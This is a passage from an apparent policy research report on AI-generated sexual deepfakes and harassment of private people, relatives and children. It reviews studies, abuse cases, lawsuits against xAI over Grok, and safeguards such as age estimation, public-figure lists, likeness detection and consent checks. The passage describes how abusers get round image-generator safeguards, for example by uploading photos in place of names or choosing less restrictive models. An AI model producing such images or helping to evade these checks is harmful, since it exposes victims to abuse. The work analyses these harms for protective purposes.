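| Cui and colleagues | Images and videos on a request board | Anyone the software did not class as a celebrity | 55.8% |
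| Cui and colleagues | Requests on the same board | As above | 74.75% |
| Fontana and colleagues | People in intimate images Grok made on X | Anyone the model labelled a private individual | 22.7% |

The two largest 2026 studies of images, by Cui and colleagues and by Fontana and colleagues, differ partly because of who was posting. About 91% of posts on the request board were anonymous, so a user could upload a colleague's picture with little risk. On X, the request comes from an account and appears in public, often where the person depicted can see it, and by February 2026 the user also had to be a paying subscriber. Someone who wants fake images of an acquaintance therefore has good reasons not to request them there.

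X and the board also differ in where the photographs come from. On X, the easiest pictures to use are those already on the site, which often belong to people who post for an audience. Users of the board supply the pictures themselves.

The two results also differ because the studies define fame differently. Cui and colleagues class a content creator with 3,000 followers as a non-celebrity, but Fontana and colleagues class the same person as having a public role. If Fontana and colleagues counted their "other" category as private individuals, the share of private individuals would rise from 22.7% to 39.4% for the same images.

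Neither study covers what people make in private, with an app or on their own computer. Stephan describes an Australian civil servant who made fake nude images of at least 16 colleagues and kept them on a phone, where no survey of public websites would have found them. If attackers who know their victims tend to work this way, studies of public material will undercount private individuals.

Current evidence suggests that private individuals make up a substantial part of the visible material, and probably most of it where users can request anyone they like. But few private individuals are as likely to be targeted as the celebrities on the request board, where the celebrity items showed about 2,700 different people, an average of roughly four items each.

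Estimating an ordinary person's risk requires a survey of the public. Stephan cites a 2019 survey of people in the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. In it, 864 respondents (14.1%) said that someone had made, shared or threatened to share a digitally altered sexual image of them. The sample was not representative, and the survey predates today's image generators.

### Private individuals are not necessarily bystanders

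Cui and colleagues' data do not establish their conclusion that users mostly target people in their own social circles. The software determined whether the public would know a person, not whether the requester did, so it would count a stranger's holiday photograph the same way as a picture of a classmate. Some requesters evidently knew the person, since a few of the image-makers demanded to hear about the relationship, but the researchers do not report how many requesters did.

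An acquaintance of the harasser is usually the primary target rather than a bystander. If a man requests fake images of his former girlfriend, she is the primary target, even though she is a private individual. If he requests images of her sister to hurt his former girlfriend, the sister is a bystander. Each request would add one to the count of non-celebrities.

These methods would miss much of the harassment in the Ohio case. Strahler's fabricated video of a woman with her father would count as one non-celebrity item on the request board, or as two private individuals in the Grok data. Neither count would record that the daughter was the primary target. The mothers he threatened and the co-workers who received the video would appear only if he had also put them in an image. He also sent much of his material by phone, which neither study could observe.

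About 14% of the Grok conversations that Fontana and colleagues confirmed involved images of two or more people. Some of those people may have been related, but the researchers did not record how they were connected, and some were probably celebrities whom a user wanted to see together.

### Threats against the families of people in public life

Surveys of politicians, judges and journalists could measure collateral targeting more directly. These people often know why somebody is attacking them, and they can report a threat against a child or partner even if no image exists. But some figures that appear relevant cover only the respondents themselves.

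UN News' *When justice fails* cites a UN Women survey in which 41% of women in public life who had experienced digital violence also reported offline attacks or harassment linked to it. The figure does not show how many of the attacks reached a woman's family or involved AI. It also cannot be applied to all women in public life, because it covers only those who had experienced digital violence.

An older survey did ask about images. Stephan reports that in 2016, 42% of 55 women parliamentarians from 39 countries had seen "extremely humiliating or sexually charged" images of themselves on social media, including doctored nudes. The sample is small, so the percentage is imprecise, and this survey also leaves out relatives.

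Stephan also compiled 100 incidents from 14 countries in which somebody used synthetic intimate images against a public official, 92 of them since 2022. All but three of the officials were women, and at least 42 of the attacks came at critical political moments such as election campaigns. The collection shows that even city commissioners and civil servants, some barely known outside their workplace, face this abuse. But Stephan searched for images of officials, so a fabricated picture of a mayor's daughter would not have been included. The search also relied on English-language reports, and the total is not an estimate of how common such attacks are.

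The older stalking surveys have the opposite limitation, because they covered relatives but predate today's generative tools. Combining the two kinds of figure would not produce a rate for AI-assisted threats against families, because the figures cover different people and acts.

### What a count of bystanders would need

A study that set out to count bystanders would have to treat the whole campaign as its unit, where the studies above count images, requests or the people in them. For each campaign, researchers would need to record:

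- who the primary target was, and whether that person was publicly known;
- every other person the attacker depicted, contacted, threatened or located, and that person's tie to the primary target;
- which of those acts involved AI, since an attacker may fabricate an image but find an address in an ordinary directory;
- what the attacker demanded or said, as evidence of the aim;
- whether the attacker had simply confused one person with another.

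Studies would also have to include campaigns that reached only the primary target. Without those campaigns, researchers could describe collateral targeting but not estimate how often it happens.

Collecting images from public websites is a poor way to obtain this information. To discover that the women in two pictures are sisters, researchers would have to identify them, which could expose private victims to further harm. The text of users' requests is a more promising source. A user who writes that a photograph shows his ex-wife's sister reveals the relationship and perhaps the motive, and researchers could record both without learning anyone's name.

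Helplines are better placed to collect data on targets with no public profile. Advisers at the UK's National Stalking Helpline were already recording stalking's effects on people other than the victim in 2018. They could also ask whether the stalker had used a fabricated image, video or voice, whom it imitated and who received it. The answers would come only from people who sought help, so they would not give a national rate, but a general survey could ask the same questions.

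Both approaches depend on what the primary target knows. She could report a fake image of her brother that the stalker sent to her, even if her brother never saw it, but not one sent only to her brother if he decided not to tell her.

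## How are children drawn in, and are they better protected?

Callers to the UK's National Stalking Helpline who described a stalker's effect on somebody else mentioned children more often than partners, friends or colleagues. The law in many countries and the policies of most large AI developers forbid sexual images of any child, a protection that adults lack. How much this helps depends on how the child is drawn into the harassment.

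### Children of the primary target

*South Florida woman says casual dating connection led to years-long stalking ordeal* (Matter, 2026) reports on a woman who briefly dated a man she met online in 2021. Years later he accused her of sending him thousands of messages from fake numbers. A judge at first believed him and sent her to anger management classes. Detectives eventually traced some of the messages to a hotel where another woman with a past connection to the man was living. Police say the first woman's underage daughter also received disturbing messages, including explicit altered images with her mother's face. The man and the other woman now face charges of aggravated stalking of a minor. These are allegations, and the article does not mention AI, so someone may have altered the images by hand.

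The daughter received the images, but they showed an adult. A ban on sexual images of children would therefore not have stopped them, even though they were sent to frighten a child.

FOX 2 Detroit's *Wayne County attorney accused of making CSAM of relatives* describes a Michigan lawyer accused of putting the faces of children in his own family onto real abuse images and sharing them online alongside real nude photos of his ex-wife. As with the boys in the Strahler case, the images alone do not show whether the children were primary targets or bystanders.

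### Children depicted by relatives, neighbours and classmates

In other recent cases the child seems to be the primary target, and the abuser comes from the family or the local area. Tech Times UK's *Washington Man Allegedly Used AI to Turn Hundreds of Children's Public Photos* (2026) covers a federal case against a 23-year-old from Skamania County, Washington. Sheriff's deputies seized his phone when they arrested him in August 2025, and one deputy recognised local young people in the pictures. Prosecutors say the phone held screenshots of minors from social media, followed by versions of the same images in which the children appeared nude. The man allegedly told investigators he had used an app to remove clothing from hundreds of photographs, some of children as young as 12.

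The Justice Department did not say that all of those photographs showed children or came from social media, so the article's headline overstates the evidence. The man faces one charge of possession and has not been convicted. In what appears to be the same case, the local radio station KLOG (2025) reported that investigators had identified and notified 19 victims.

*Man sentenced after using AI to make sexual images of minors* (Croft, 2026) describes the case of a man who stocked drink machines in schools in Gilmer County, Georgia. In December 2024, a student told a school officer that he had asked her for pictures of herself. Investigators then found AI-generated sexual material of more than 150 people, mostly local high school girls. He had used photographs from social media, as well as photos and videos of students that he had secretly recorded. In August 2026, a judge found him guilty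 on 118 counts of sexual exploitation of children, and he received 40 years in prison followed by 20 on probation.

Many abusers are children themselves. In Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026), a practitioner named Faranda-Diedrich says that in most of the cases he has worked on, both the victims and the perpetrators were between 14 and 16, though his caseload may not be representative of cases nationally.

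### Adults depicted as the children they once were

An attacker can also use an old photograph to make a sexual image of an adult as a child. Ashley St. Clair, a 27-year-old political commentator who has a child with Elon Musk, sued his company xAI in January 2026. According to Newsday, she alleges that Grok users altered a photo of her at 14, fully dressed, to show her in a bikini. They also allegedly sexualised photos of her as an adult. She told Fortune (2026) that one of these showed her toddler's backpack in the background, so the abuse involved the child's belongings even though the child was not depicted.

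A larger suit against xAI concerns people with no public profile. Three Tennessee teenagers filed it in March 2026, and an amended complaint in July added two plaintiffs. According to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), the complaint alleges that the stepfather of one, a Wyoming woman in her twenties, used Grok to make about 7,000 explicit images and videos of her from a single photograph, taken when she was about 11, and traded them online. He died by suicide two days after police searched his devices and charged him. The other new plaintiff alleges that a classmate's adult relative used a photograph from her eighth-grade graduation, when she was 14.

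The Wyoming woman was an adult by the time Grok existed, but her case is also one of abuse within the family. She is clearly a victim, though nothing in the complaint suggests that her stepfather meant her to see the images. AFP's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images* (2026) reports another suit, which alleges that Grok produced new abuse images from decades-old pictures of the plaintiff that were themselves records of a crime.

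### Why fame does not matter under this rule

A ban on sexual images of children depends on whether the person shown appears to be under 18 and whether the content is sexual. It can apply even if nobody knows who the child is and the child has not enrolled in anything. Utah's law, as Hoodline (2026) summarises it, covers computer-generated images that appear to show a minor, as well as images "created, adapted, or modified" to depict an identifiable one.

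Consent is no defence either, because a child cannot agree to appear in such an image and a parent cannot agree on the child's behalf. This makes the rule much simpler to apply than one for adults, where a moderator may have to find out whether the person pictured gave permission. St. Clair's complaint shows how little protection a consent rule can give adults. According to TheWrap's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Ex Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok-Generated Sexual Images*, Grok told her that it would not alter her images without her explicit consent, but users allegedly went on making altered images of her.

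The people depicted in the Georgia case were between 11 and 50 years old. All 118 counts were for exploiting children, although the man had treated photographs of adults in the same way.

### How a generator applies it

A company that runs its own image generator can check for children at several points. Software can check whether the request mentions an age, a school year or a word such as "daughter", estimate the age of anyone in an uploaded photograph, and check the finished picture before the user sees it. If any of these checks finds a child in a sexual context, the system should refuse. In the United States, the company must report suspected child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes reports to the police.

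The Wyoming woman's complaint alleges that xAI sent only one report about her, in February 2026, after her stepfather requested an especially violent image. CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* says the company allegedly submitted only the original, innocent photograph, without the generated images or the IP address that could have led police to the stepfather, and did not answer when investigators asked for them. xAI did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment.

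If this is accurate, the girl in the photograph was about 11, too young for the difficulty of judging ages near 18 to explain the failure. The company recognised one request as child abuse, but its product made thousands of other images from the same picture. The complaint also alleges that the stepfather chose Grok because other AI models were more restrictive. Those models' refusals may therefore have worked as intended without protecting her.

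Lieff Cabraser, a law firm representing the plaintiffs, says NCMEC found that police could not act on 90% of xAI's reports because the reports lacked information about the user. According to Michigan Public, NCMEC wrote in March 2026 that many providers send reports without enough detail, because the law does not require it.

The number of reports is a poor measure of how well children are protected. An NCMEC official quoted in Y102.5 Charleston's *Woman Claims Stepdad Used AI To Turn Photos Of Her* (2026) said the organization received more than 400,000 reports related to AI-generated abuse material in 2025. Croft cites NCMEC's count of about 158,000 images and videos that its staff had classified as AI-generated in reports from the three years to December 2025. The first figure counts reports and the second counts files, so neither gives the number of children involved.

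In early January 2026, X responded to criticism of Grok by promising to remove illegal images and suspend the users who asked for them. X announced no change to the generator, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). Punishment may deter some users, but it comes after the image has been made.

Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't check their requests or uploads, but it can still influence what the model is able to draw through the choice of training data. Stability AI, which makes the open-weight Stable Diffusion models and is now a defendant in the same suit, said in 2022 that it had filtered explicit material out of the training data for version 2. A model trained without explicit pictures is less able to produce them, whether of children or adults. The plaintiffs allege that Stability AI reversed course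 in later versions after users complained. The company told NPR that it has "implemented robust safeguards" and takes safety seriously.

### Errors near 18

Age estimation is least useful for teenagers, who make up many of the known victims. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six age-estimation programs in 2024 and found that the best were off by about three years on average on a large set of visa photographs. Errors were almost always larger for female faces, and most victims are women and girls.

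If the software's average error is three years, and errors follow a bell curve and are equally large at every age, then a cut-off at an estimated age of 18 would wrongly pass roughly 30% of 16-year-olds as adults. Raising the cut-off to 25 would reduce this to about 1%, but the software would then treat about 90% of 20-year-olds as children. Real errors for teenagers may be smaller than the average for all ages. But errors may be larger for a screenshot from a party, which may be blurred, filtered or taken from the side, than for a visa photograph, which is sharp and shows the face from the front.

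A high age cut-off does much less harm when software screens sexual edits of real people than when a shop sells alcohol. A shop that refused to serve nine out of ten 20-year-olds would soon lose customers, but a young adult whose picture the software wrongly blocks is usually better off. The high cut-off disadvantages adults editing pictures of themselves and anyone whose harmless beach photograph the system mistakes for something sexual.

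People also struggle to judge age from images. Reuters reporters investigating Grok could not immediately establish the ages of most of the women targeted through it, according to Dawn's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot is facing widespread backlash on X*. In one photograph, the woman wore clothes resembling a school uniform, and the user's request mentioned school. A cautious system could have refused on that basis without estimating her age. The same uncertainty about age affects the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate that about 23,000 of Grok's sexualised images appeared to show children.

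Refusing to undress anyone would make the guess unnecessary. When NPR asked chatbots to put a woman in a bikini, Google's and OpenAI's refused, and the free version of Grok returned an error.

### What falls outside the rule

Even with perfect age estimation, a ban on sexual images of children would not cover much of what harassers do with children. A fabricated picture of a target's son bruised, crying or tied to a chair could terrify his mother, but the ban does not apply because the picture is not sexual. A general ban on graphic violence might cover it if the picture is bloody enough. Both rules would usually allow a humiliating picture of a clothed child, though it could make school unbearable for that child.

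Images on the border of sexual content cause a different problem, because an automated filter can use only the picture and the request to classify a degrading image as sexual or not. In Brisbane, a 56-year-old former software developer altered public photographs of a school's female staff and students, and of models at a fashion show. He emailed the results to several schools and the event's organisers in September 2023. A jury convicted him of stalking, distributing intimate images and distributing child exploitation material, the last over an altered picture of a 13-year-old girl. InDaily Queensland's *Mum speaks out after deepfake nudes sent to prestigious school* (2026) reports that the judge thought the images fell short of the extreme depravity often seen in such cases, and sentenced him to two years in prison. Unlike a filter, the court could weigh the context and the effect on the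 victims.

Written threats are even further from what the rule covers. A message that names a child's school and the time lessons end may contain no image and no forbidden word. The same is true of spoken threats, such as those in the video about Judge Johnson.

### Parents as protectors and as abusers

Children usually depend on a parent to complain to a platform, speak to the police or bring a lawsuit. The mother of the girl in the graduation photograph has spoken publicly on her behalf. Parents also decide what the child should know. The 13-year-old in the Brisbane case has not seen the picture of herself, and her mother told the court she struggles with how and when to tell her daughter.

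This arrangement fails if the abuser is the parent. Hoodline describes a Utah case in which a mother found abuse images on her husband's phone that he had allegedly made with AI from pictures of their daughter. He allegedly also admitted it to a therapist and a church leader, who both reported him to child protection services. In a Michigan case, relatives gave the alleged images to the authorities. Each case came to light because another adult had access to the evidence and acted on it, but a child who lives with only the abuser may have no such adult.

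A safeguard that accepts a parent's permission would therefore not stop an abuser who is the child's parent. If a generator had asked the Utah father to confirm that he was the child's parent before editing a picture, he could have truthfully said yes. A complaint form that only a parent may submit also relies on someone who may be the abuser. No parent can waive the ban on sexual images of children, but someone still has to notice and report the images that get through.

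Parents may also supply the photographs when they share pictures with relatives, other families, coaches and school photographers, without knowing how someone will use them. OECD's *Photographer Charged for Using Grok AI to Generate Child Abuse Material* (2026) reports that a photographer in Bentonville, Arkansas, faces more than 200 charges. Several families are suing xAI, and xAI is suing him for breaking its terms of service. His occupation shows why parents cannot assume that everyone with a legitimate copy is safe, though it does not prove that the pictures came from his work.

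### Advice to post fewer pictures

Governments now warn parents, schools and sports teams to be careful about posting pictures of children, according to *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026). The advice would probably have helped some of the children in the Washington case, since their pictures allegedly came from social media. A private account makes it harder for a stranger or a distant acquaintance to get a usable photograph.

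The advice would have done less in the other cases. The Georgia man secretly recorded some of his victims at school. The Wyoming woman says that someone she trusted photographed her asleep on the couch, so the picture never needed to be online. In Brisbane, the photographs were already public, and a parent may have little say over what a school or fashion show publishes. It is also impossible to tell from court cases how many children the advice protects, because children whose pictures nobody found don't appear in them.

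The main objection is that the advice makes families responsible for preventing someone else's crime. They have to give up school photographs, team pages and albums for distant grandparents, while the company that runs the generator may change nothing. It can also lead people to blame a parent who posted an ordinary picture. One of the Brisbane victims told the court, "I do not want to be afraid of photography". Shultz similarly objects that laws that rely on removing images take effect only once an image exists and someone has found it. Limiting who can see a child's pictures is still an easy precaution against strangers, but it does little against a stepfather who already has access to them.

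## Do lists of public figures protect anyone else?

A filter can apply the ban on sexual images of children without identifying the child. For adults, companies have often relied on public-figure lists, which protect particular people the company can recognise by name, face, voice or press coverage. Companies designed most of these lists for actors, singers and politicians.

### How a company recognises a protected person

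The simplest method is to block names. Software refuses any request that contains a name on a list. This works against a user who wants a fake picture of a famous singer, because the model was trained on captioned photographs of her and the user only has to type her name. If a user wants to depict his former girlfriend's mother, the model probably wasn't trained on pictures of her, so he has to upload a photograph, and his request may not include a name for the software to match.

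The software checks uploads by comparing faces. It converts each listed person's face and the face in the uploaded or finished picture into sets of numbers called templates, then measures how similar the templates are. If the similarity is above a chosen threshold, it treats the faces as the same person's. Raising the threshold means fewer strangers are mistaken for people on the list, but more real matches are missed. Voice matching works the same way.

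A company can also train software to recognise a fixed set of celebrities, but deciding who counts as one is difficult. Cui and colleagues tested an existing celebrity classifier on their 100 hand-labelled images, and it was right on 68, compared with 88 for the system they used instead. They point out that these classifiers can recognise only the people in their training data, while fame differs between communities and changes over time.

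With enrolment, the protected person must first prove her identity and supply a picture or recording of herself. The platform then searches other people's uploads for her likeness.

A company that relies on press coverage may keep no list of people. Its moderators treat news reports about a fake or leaked image as evidence that the person in it did not consent. In practice, this still favours people whom journalists write about.

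### What the main services do now

OpenAI tried to prevent its older DALL·E models from depicting any public figure. When it added image generation to GPT-4o in March 2025, it began to allow pictures of adult public figures and let those who objected opt out, according to the system card (the company's safety report on a model) quoted by Willison in *Introducing 4o Image Generation*. OpenAI's head of model behaviour at the time, writing as reservoirsamples in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, explained that the company did not want to judge who was "important enough" to protect, so it let anyone the models could depict opt out.

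The opt-out is less universal than it sounds, because a model can usually depict someone on request only if its training data contained many pictures of them. It is unclear whether the opt-out also covered a private individual whose photograph a user uploaded. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, mentions no list. It describes checks on the request, the uploaded picture and the finished image. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* prohibits some uses of anyone's face or voice without consent, whether or not the person is famous.

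OpenAI tightened the rules of its video generator, Sora, for celebrities but loosened them for everyone else. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI tightens guardrails around celebrity deepfakes* reports that Sora 2 at first let celebrities opt out, and that OpenAI began requiring their permission after many inappropriate videos appeared. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* shows that at launch the company restricted uploads of images showing any realistic person, which would have protected a target's mother as much as an actor. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* reports that rules OpenAI published on 23 March 2026 let users upload such images after declaring that the people in them had consented. SecurityBrief UK reports that this included photographs of family and friends.

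Google and ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, have both used lists of prominent people. As of 2025, Google's developer documentation for its image and video models described a filter for photorealistic depictions of celebrities. ElevenLabs introduced "no-go voices" in 2024 to stop users cloning the voices of political candidates, starting with those running for US president or British prime minister. Neither safeguard would protect a candidate's brother who was not prominent himself.

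X's January 2026 restriction on revealing edits by Grok was meant to cover any real person, not just those on a list, but it did not prevent such edits of famous people. In the images that Fontana and colleagues collected afterwards, the people their software identified most often included Donald Trump, who appeared in 20 conversations, and Elon Musk, who owns both X and xAI. The software's identifications were correct about 85% of the time. If xAI had a list of famous faces in early 2026, the list did not reliably protect even Musk.

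Meta treats press coverage as one possible sign that an intimate image is non-consensual. It also bans scams that use a famous person's picture without permission, and in October 2024 it began testing face recognition to catch such advertisements. For other people, its impersonation rules mainly concern fake accounts, according to *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, a June 2026 ruling by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions.

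YouTube has gone furthest in opening its detection tool to ordinary people, although it started with celebrities. *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026) traces the expansion. YouTube announced the tool in December 2024 with Creative Artists Agency, a talent agency, and planned to test it with award-winning actors and top athletes. Creators in its revenue-sharing programme got access in October 2025, followed by a pilot group of officials, candidates and journalists in March 2026, and talent agencies and their clients in April. In May YouTube extended it to all creators aged 18 or over. A spokesperson said anybody could use it, according to Engadget's *YouTube's AI deepfake detection tool is now available to all creators*.

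To enrol, a person must own or manage a channel, agree to biometric processing, and submit a government ID and a short video of their face. YouTube says verification can take up to five days and the tool is unavailable in some countries. The system scans each new upload once and shows possible matches to the enrolled person, who can ask for removal. Rijo reports that since August 2026 a person can also file a claim that blocks the video. The uploader can dispute the claim by saying, for example, that the video is parody or shows somebody else.

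In September, YouTube added voice as an extra signal for improving matches, as Macdonald (2026) reports in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*. On 4 December, the company began introducing a separate detector for imitated singing voices. Diab (2026), in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*, says the detector is for participating artists and their representatives, so the newest part of the system again begins with performers.

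| Company | Safeguard | Who can benefit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opt-out from generated images (2025) | Anyone the model can depict, in practice mostly public figures |
| Google | Filter for photorealistic celebrities (as of 2025) | People Google classes as celebrities |
| ElevenLabs | Blocked voices (from 2024) | Political candidates at first |
| xAI | Restriction on revealing edits (2026) | Any real person, but often ineffective |
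| Meta | Press reports as evidence; face matching in scam advertisements | People in the news; public figures |
| YouTube | Enrolment by face, with voice as an extra signal | Adults who own or manage a channel |

### Two public figures whom Meta treated differently

The two cases in the Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) showed the problem with relying on press coverage. Both concerned AI-generated nudes, one resembling an Indian public figure and the other an American one.

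A user had already posted the American image on Facebook, and Meta's specialists had reviewed it, removed it and added it to a bank of known images. When another user posted the same image, Meta's system removed it automatically through hash matching, which finds copies of a picture by comparing short digital fingerprints.

The Indian woman's image stayed on Instagram after a user reported it. Meta's system closed the report and then the appeal without anyone reviewing either. Meta removed the image only after the Board took up the case, and did not add it to a bank until the Board asked why it had not.

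Meta said it learned from media reports that the American image was spreading, and that it had seen no such reports about the Indian one. It also said it did not bank every image that broke this rule, because banking can lead to wrongful removals.

The Board called this worrying because many victims are not in the public eye and must either accept that the images will spread or search for and report every copy. It told Meta not to rely too heavily on press coverage, since journalists are unlikely to report on a private individual's images.

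Both women were public figures, so the cases do not directly show how Meta treated private individuals. But if a well-known woman in India got too little coverage to trigger the safeguard, a target's sister would have had even less chance. Coverage can also harm a private individual, because a news story about a fabricated image of her may alert people to it who would never have seen it.

By 2026 Meta had revised its policy to mention AI-generated images explicitly, but it still accepted media reports as one sign of non-consent. Meta told the Board that its criteria were the same for public and non-public figures. The Board replied that the only effective option for people who are not public figures seemed to be reporting the image themselves.

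### How much a perfect list could cover

The 1,822 target entries in Fontana and colleagues' Grok data allow a rough estimate of the most that lists could achieve. Suppose that a list included everyone in a category, recognised them every time and blocked every request:

| Who is on the list | Entries covered | Share of 1,822 |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities and politicians | 533 | 29% |
| The above, plus content creators and adult content creators | 1,104 | 61% |
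| The above, plus everyone labelled "other" | 1,408 | 77% |

The third row may be an overestimate, because "other" may include people with no public profile. Even so, it leaves out 414 entries, or 23%, all labelled as private individuals.

A real list would fall short of these upper limits. If half of the content creators and adult creators enrolled, and the software recognised 90% of all listed people, the 61% would fall to about 40%.

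The estimates also depend on the model's unreliable role labels. The 29% is probably the most reliable of the three, because most of the labelling errors did not involve celebrities or politicians. The 61% is much less certain, because moving people between "content creator" and "private individual" changes it directly.

On the anonymous request board that Cui and colleagues studied, a perfect list of celebrities would have missed 55.8% of the images and videos and about three-quarters of the requests. It would have protected an even smaller share of the people depicted, because each celebrity tended to appear in several items.

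A list would also be hard to apply there. Cui and colleagues estimate that a single family of open-weight models produced 66.5% of the videos. A company can check a list when people use its service, but it cannot make someone keep the check on a downloaded copy. A platform could still compare faces against the list when a user uploads a video.

Neither study counted bystanders, so none of these percentages is a share of them. A list could protect a smaller share of bystanders than these figures suggest, because a target's relatives and colleagues need not be well known. In the Ohio case, a perfect list of celebrities, politicians and online creators would apparently have protected none of the women Strahler harassed or the relatives and co-workers he involved.

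A list also protects only people whose likeness the attacker uses. It would not have stopped him from finding the mothers' phone numbers, threatening them or sending videos to a woman's colleagues.

### What lists do well

Lists make more sense against political deception and fraud. A fabricated concession speech works because voters recognise the candidate, and a fake investment advertisement because strangers trust the celebrity in it. Relatively few people are worth impersonating to a large audience, and companies can identify many of them in advance, for example from the candidates' names that election authorities publish. When YouTube opened its tool to officials and journalists, its vice-president of government affairs told Axios that the expansion was about "the integrity of the public conversation".

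Checking a request against a list of names also takes almost no computing power, and face matching needs only one good reference image for each person. A protected person does not have to find and report every copy. In the Meta case, the American image came down automatically the second time it was posted.

A short list also produces fewer false matches. Suppose face-matching software confuses two different people once in every million comparisons. If the list contains 10,000 people, about 1% of unlisted faces will wrongly match someone on it. If it contains 100 million, each unlisted face will wrongly match about 100 people on average. A stricter matching threshold would reduce these errors but miss more faces that a generator had slightly changed.

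Blocking everyone on a list can also block legitimate uses. OpenAI said it stopped excluding all public figures partly to allow educational, historical, satirical and political uses. YouTube lets enrolled people decide what to challenge. Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026) reports that creators had flagged relatively few videos for removal, and quotes a YouTube executive who said most matches were "fairly benign or additive to their overall business". That suggests the tool does not lead to mass removals. However, creators who earn money from attention may tolerate uses of their face that would distress a private individual.

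Lists of public figures have a limited use against personal harassment. Politicians and performers are often primary targets, and blocking fabricated pornography of a senator also spares her children from seeing it. But an attacker can still use her husband's face if he is not on the list.

### Adding the relatives of listed people

A company could extend its list of public figures to include their relatives. Each public figure could name a partner, parents, siblings and children, and the company would collect a photograph of each and treat them all as protected.

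YouTube already allows something close to this, although not specifically for families. Several people who appear on a channel can enrol through it if each is an adult and an owner or manager of the channel. A creator could therefore enable her sister to enrol by making her a manager. If the system finds a video containing several people enrolled through the same channel, it displays their full legal names to everyone authorised to review matches. This helps the team sort the results, but it also lets anyone with that access, including a former partner whom nobody has removed, see who else has enrolled.

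A list of relatives would create the same risk on a much larger scale. To check who qualifies, the company would need to know, for example, that a man is a particular senator's brother. A record of names, faces and family ties would help a harasser, who otherwise has to work out who the relatives are. An employee could misuse it, or a hacker could steal it. A user might also guess that a woman was related to somebody important if a generator refused a harmless edit of her photograph but normally accepted such edits of strangers.

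Better design could reduce this danger. The company could check the relationship once, delete the evidence, and keep only a face template marked "protected", without recording why. Each relative could enrol separately, so no public figure could add someone without their agreement. That would also make it harder for an abusive husband to register his wife as a relative and receive alerts about videos of her. The company would still hold biometric data, and it would need a way to remove people after a divorce or a change of mind.

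The larger weakness is that such a list would leave out people outside the target's family, such as friends, colleagues and neighbours. In the British stalking data from 2018, advisers recorded 119 effects on particular groups of other people, and 36 of these concerned friends, colleagues or neighbours. The list would also leave out bystanders whom an attacker mistakes for someone else, because nobody can identify them in advance.

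Children would also be hard to include. They can't enrol in YouTube's tool, and adding them to another list would mean storing their faces, a decision a parent would usually make.

Above all, the extension helps only if the primary target is already on the list. It would protect a senator's mother but not the mothers in Ohio, whose daughters were private individuals. It would still be worth considering for families who face a known threat, such as those of judges or election officials, if the company kept no record of the relationships.

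### Letting everyone enrol

A company could avoid deciding who belongs on the list by letting anyone enrol their own face. Members of the public suggested this to the Oversight Board, which rejected the idea in its 2026 decision. The Board wrote that such a system would rely mainly on facial recognition, which raises serious concerns about privacy, surveillance and bias, and has disproportionately affected marginalised communities.

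The surveillance objection applies even if enrolment is voluntary. To find one enrolled woman, the software has to examine the faces of everyone else in the videos it scans. YouTube confirms that its tool examines the faces of adults and children who have not signed up, but says that it discards their data immediately and cannot identify them. It processes this data without their consent, relying on its "legitimate interests", a legal ground that does not require it. A future owner or government could also want to use the system for other purposes, such as finding protesters.

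The strongest reply is that YouTube already scans everyone's face. Once a platform does this to protect actors and politicians, private individuals suffer much of the loss of privacy whether or not they can enrol, so excluding them would preserve little of their privacy and deny them the protection. This argument is weaker for a platform like Instagram if it does not already scan ordinary posts for listed faces, because opening enrolment to everyone would then mean building the system from scratch.

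Facebook once ran face recognition for ordinary users and could alert them to photographs of themselves that other people had posted, so matching faces on a large scale is feasible. In 2021 it shut the system down amid public concern and said it would delete the face templates of more than a billion people. The theft of a database that size would be serious, because people cannot change their faces as they would a password.

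Biased matching software would give less protection to enrolled people in the groups it recognises less accurately. False matches could also burden uploaders who resemble somebody on the list, though the harm is smaller if a person reviews each match than if the software blocks the video automatically. Review becomes harder as the list grows because false matches multiply. A platform could limit false matches by comparing each new video only with listed people in the uploader's network, but this would miss anonymous accounts, which harassers have good reason to use.

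On a platform that already scans uploads, the case for universal enrolment seems stronger than the Board acknowledged, if the company stores little data and lets people withdraw easily. YouTube partly meets these conditions. It deletes the template when someone turns the tool off, but otherwise keeps it for up to three years after they last signed in.

Even then, enrolment suits people who expect strangers to misuse their faces, such as performers. A target's father has no reason to hand over his ID and a video of himself until the harassment reaches him. YouTube does not scan older videos, so if he enrols after discovering a fake, he still has to report that one himself. The tool would then check new uploads to YouTube, but it would not stop the attacker from texting the original to his daughter's colleagues.

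## Does consent verification protect people who never signed up?

Consent verification checks that the person whose face or voice a user wants to copy has agreed. It could protect someone who never signed up, such as a target's father, if the service refused to copy anyone who had not agreed. Some services work this way. Others protect only people who have signed up, or ask the user to promise that everyone has consented.

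### Three ways to check

The simplest check is a tick-box where the user declares that everyone in an uploaded photograph or recording has consented. The service contacts none of those people, so it relies entirely on the word of the user, who has the most reason to lie.

A service that requires a spoken statement asks the speaker herself for consent. She records a set sentence, and software transcribes it to check that she read the right words, then compares the recording with the voice sample to check that the same person is speaking. A harasser who has only the voicemail greeting of his target's mother should fail this check, because he has no recording of her reading the sentence.

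A live face recording works similarly for appearance. The user films her own face, and software checks that a live person is in front of the camera. The service can then let her and anyone she chooses use her likeness.

Several companies now use spoken consent checks for voice cloning. OpenAI requires a fixed consent sentence, rejects any departure from it, and lets only eligible customers copy a voice from a recording. According to xAI's *Custom Voices*, the speaker reads a phrase live, xAI compares it with the full recording, and users cannot clone a voice from an existing recording. Microsoft has speakers state their own name and the name of the company that will use the voice, which leaves a better record of who agreed to what.

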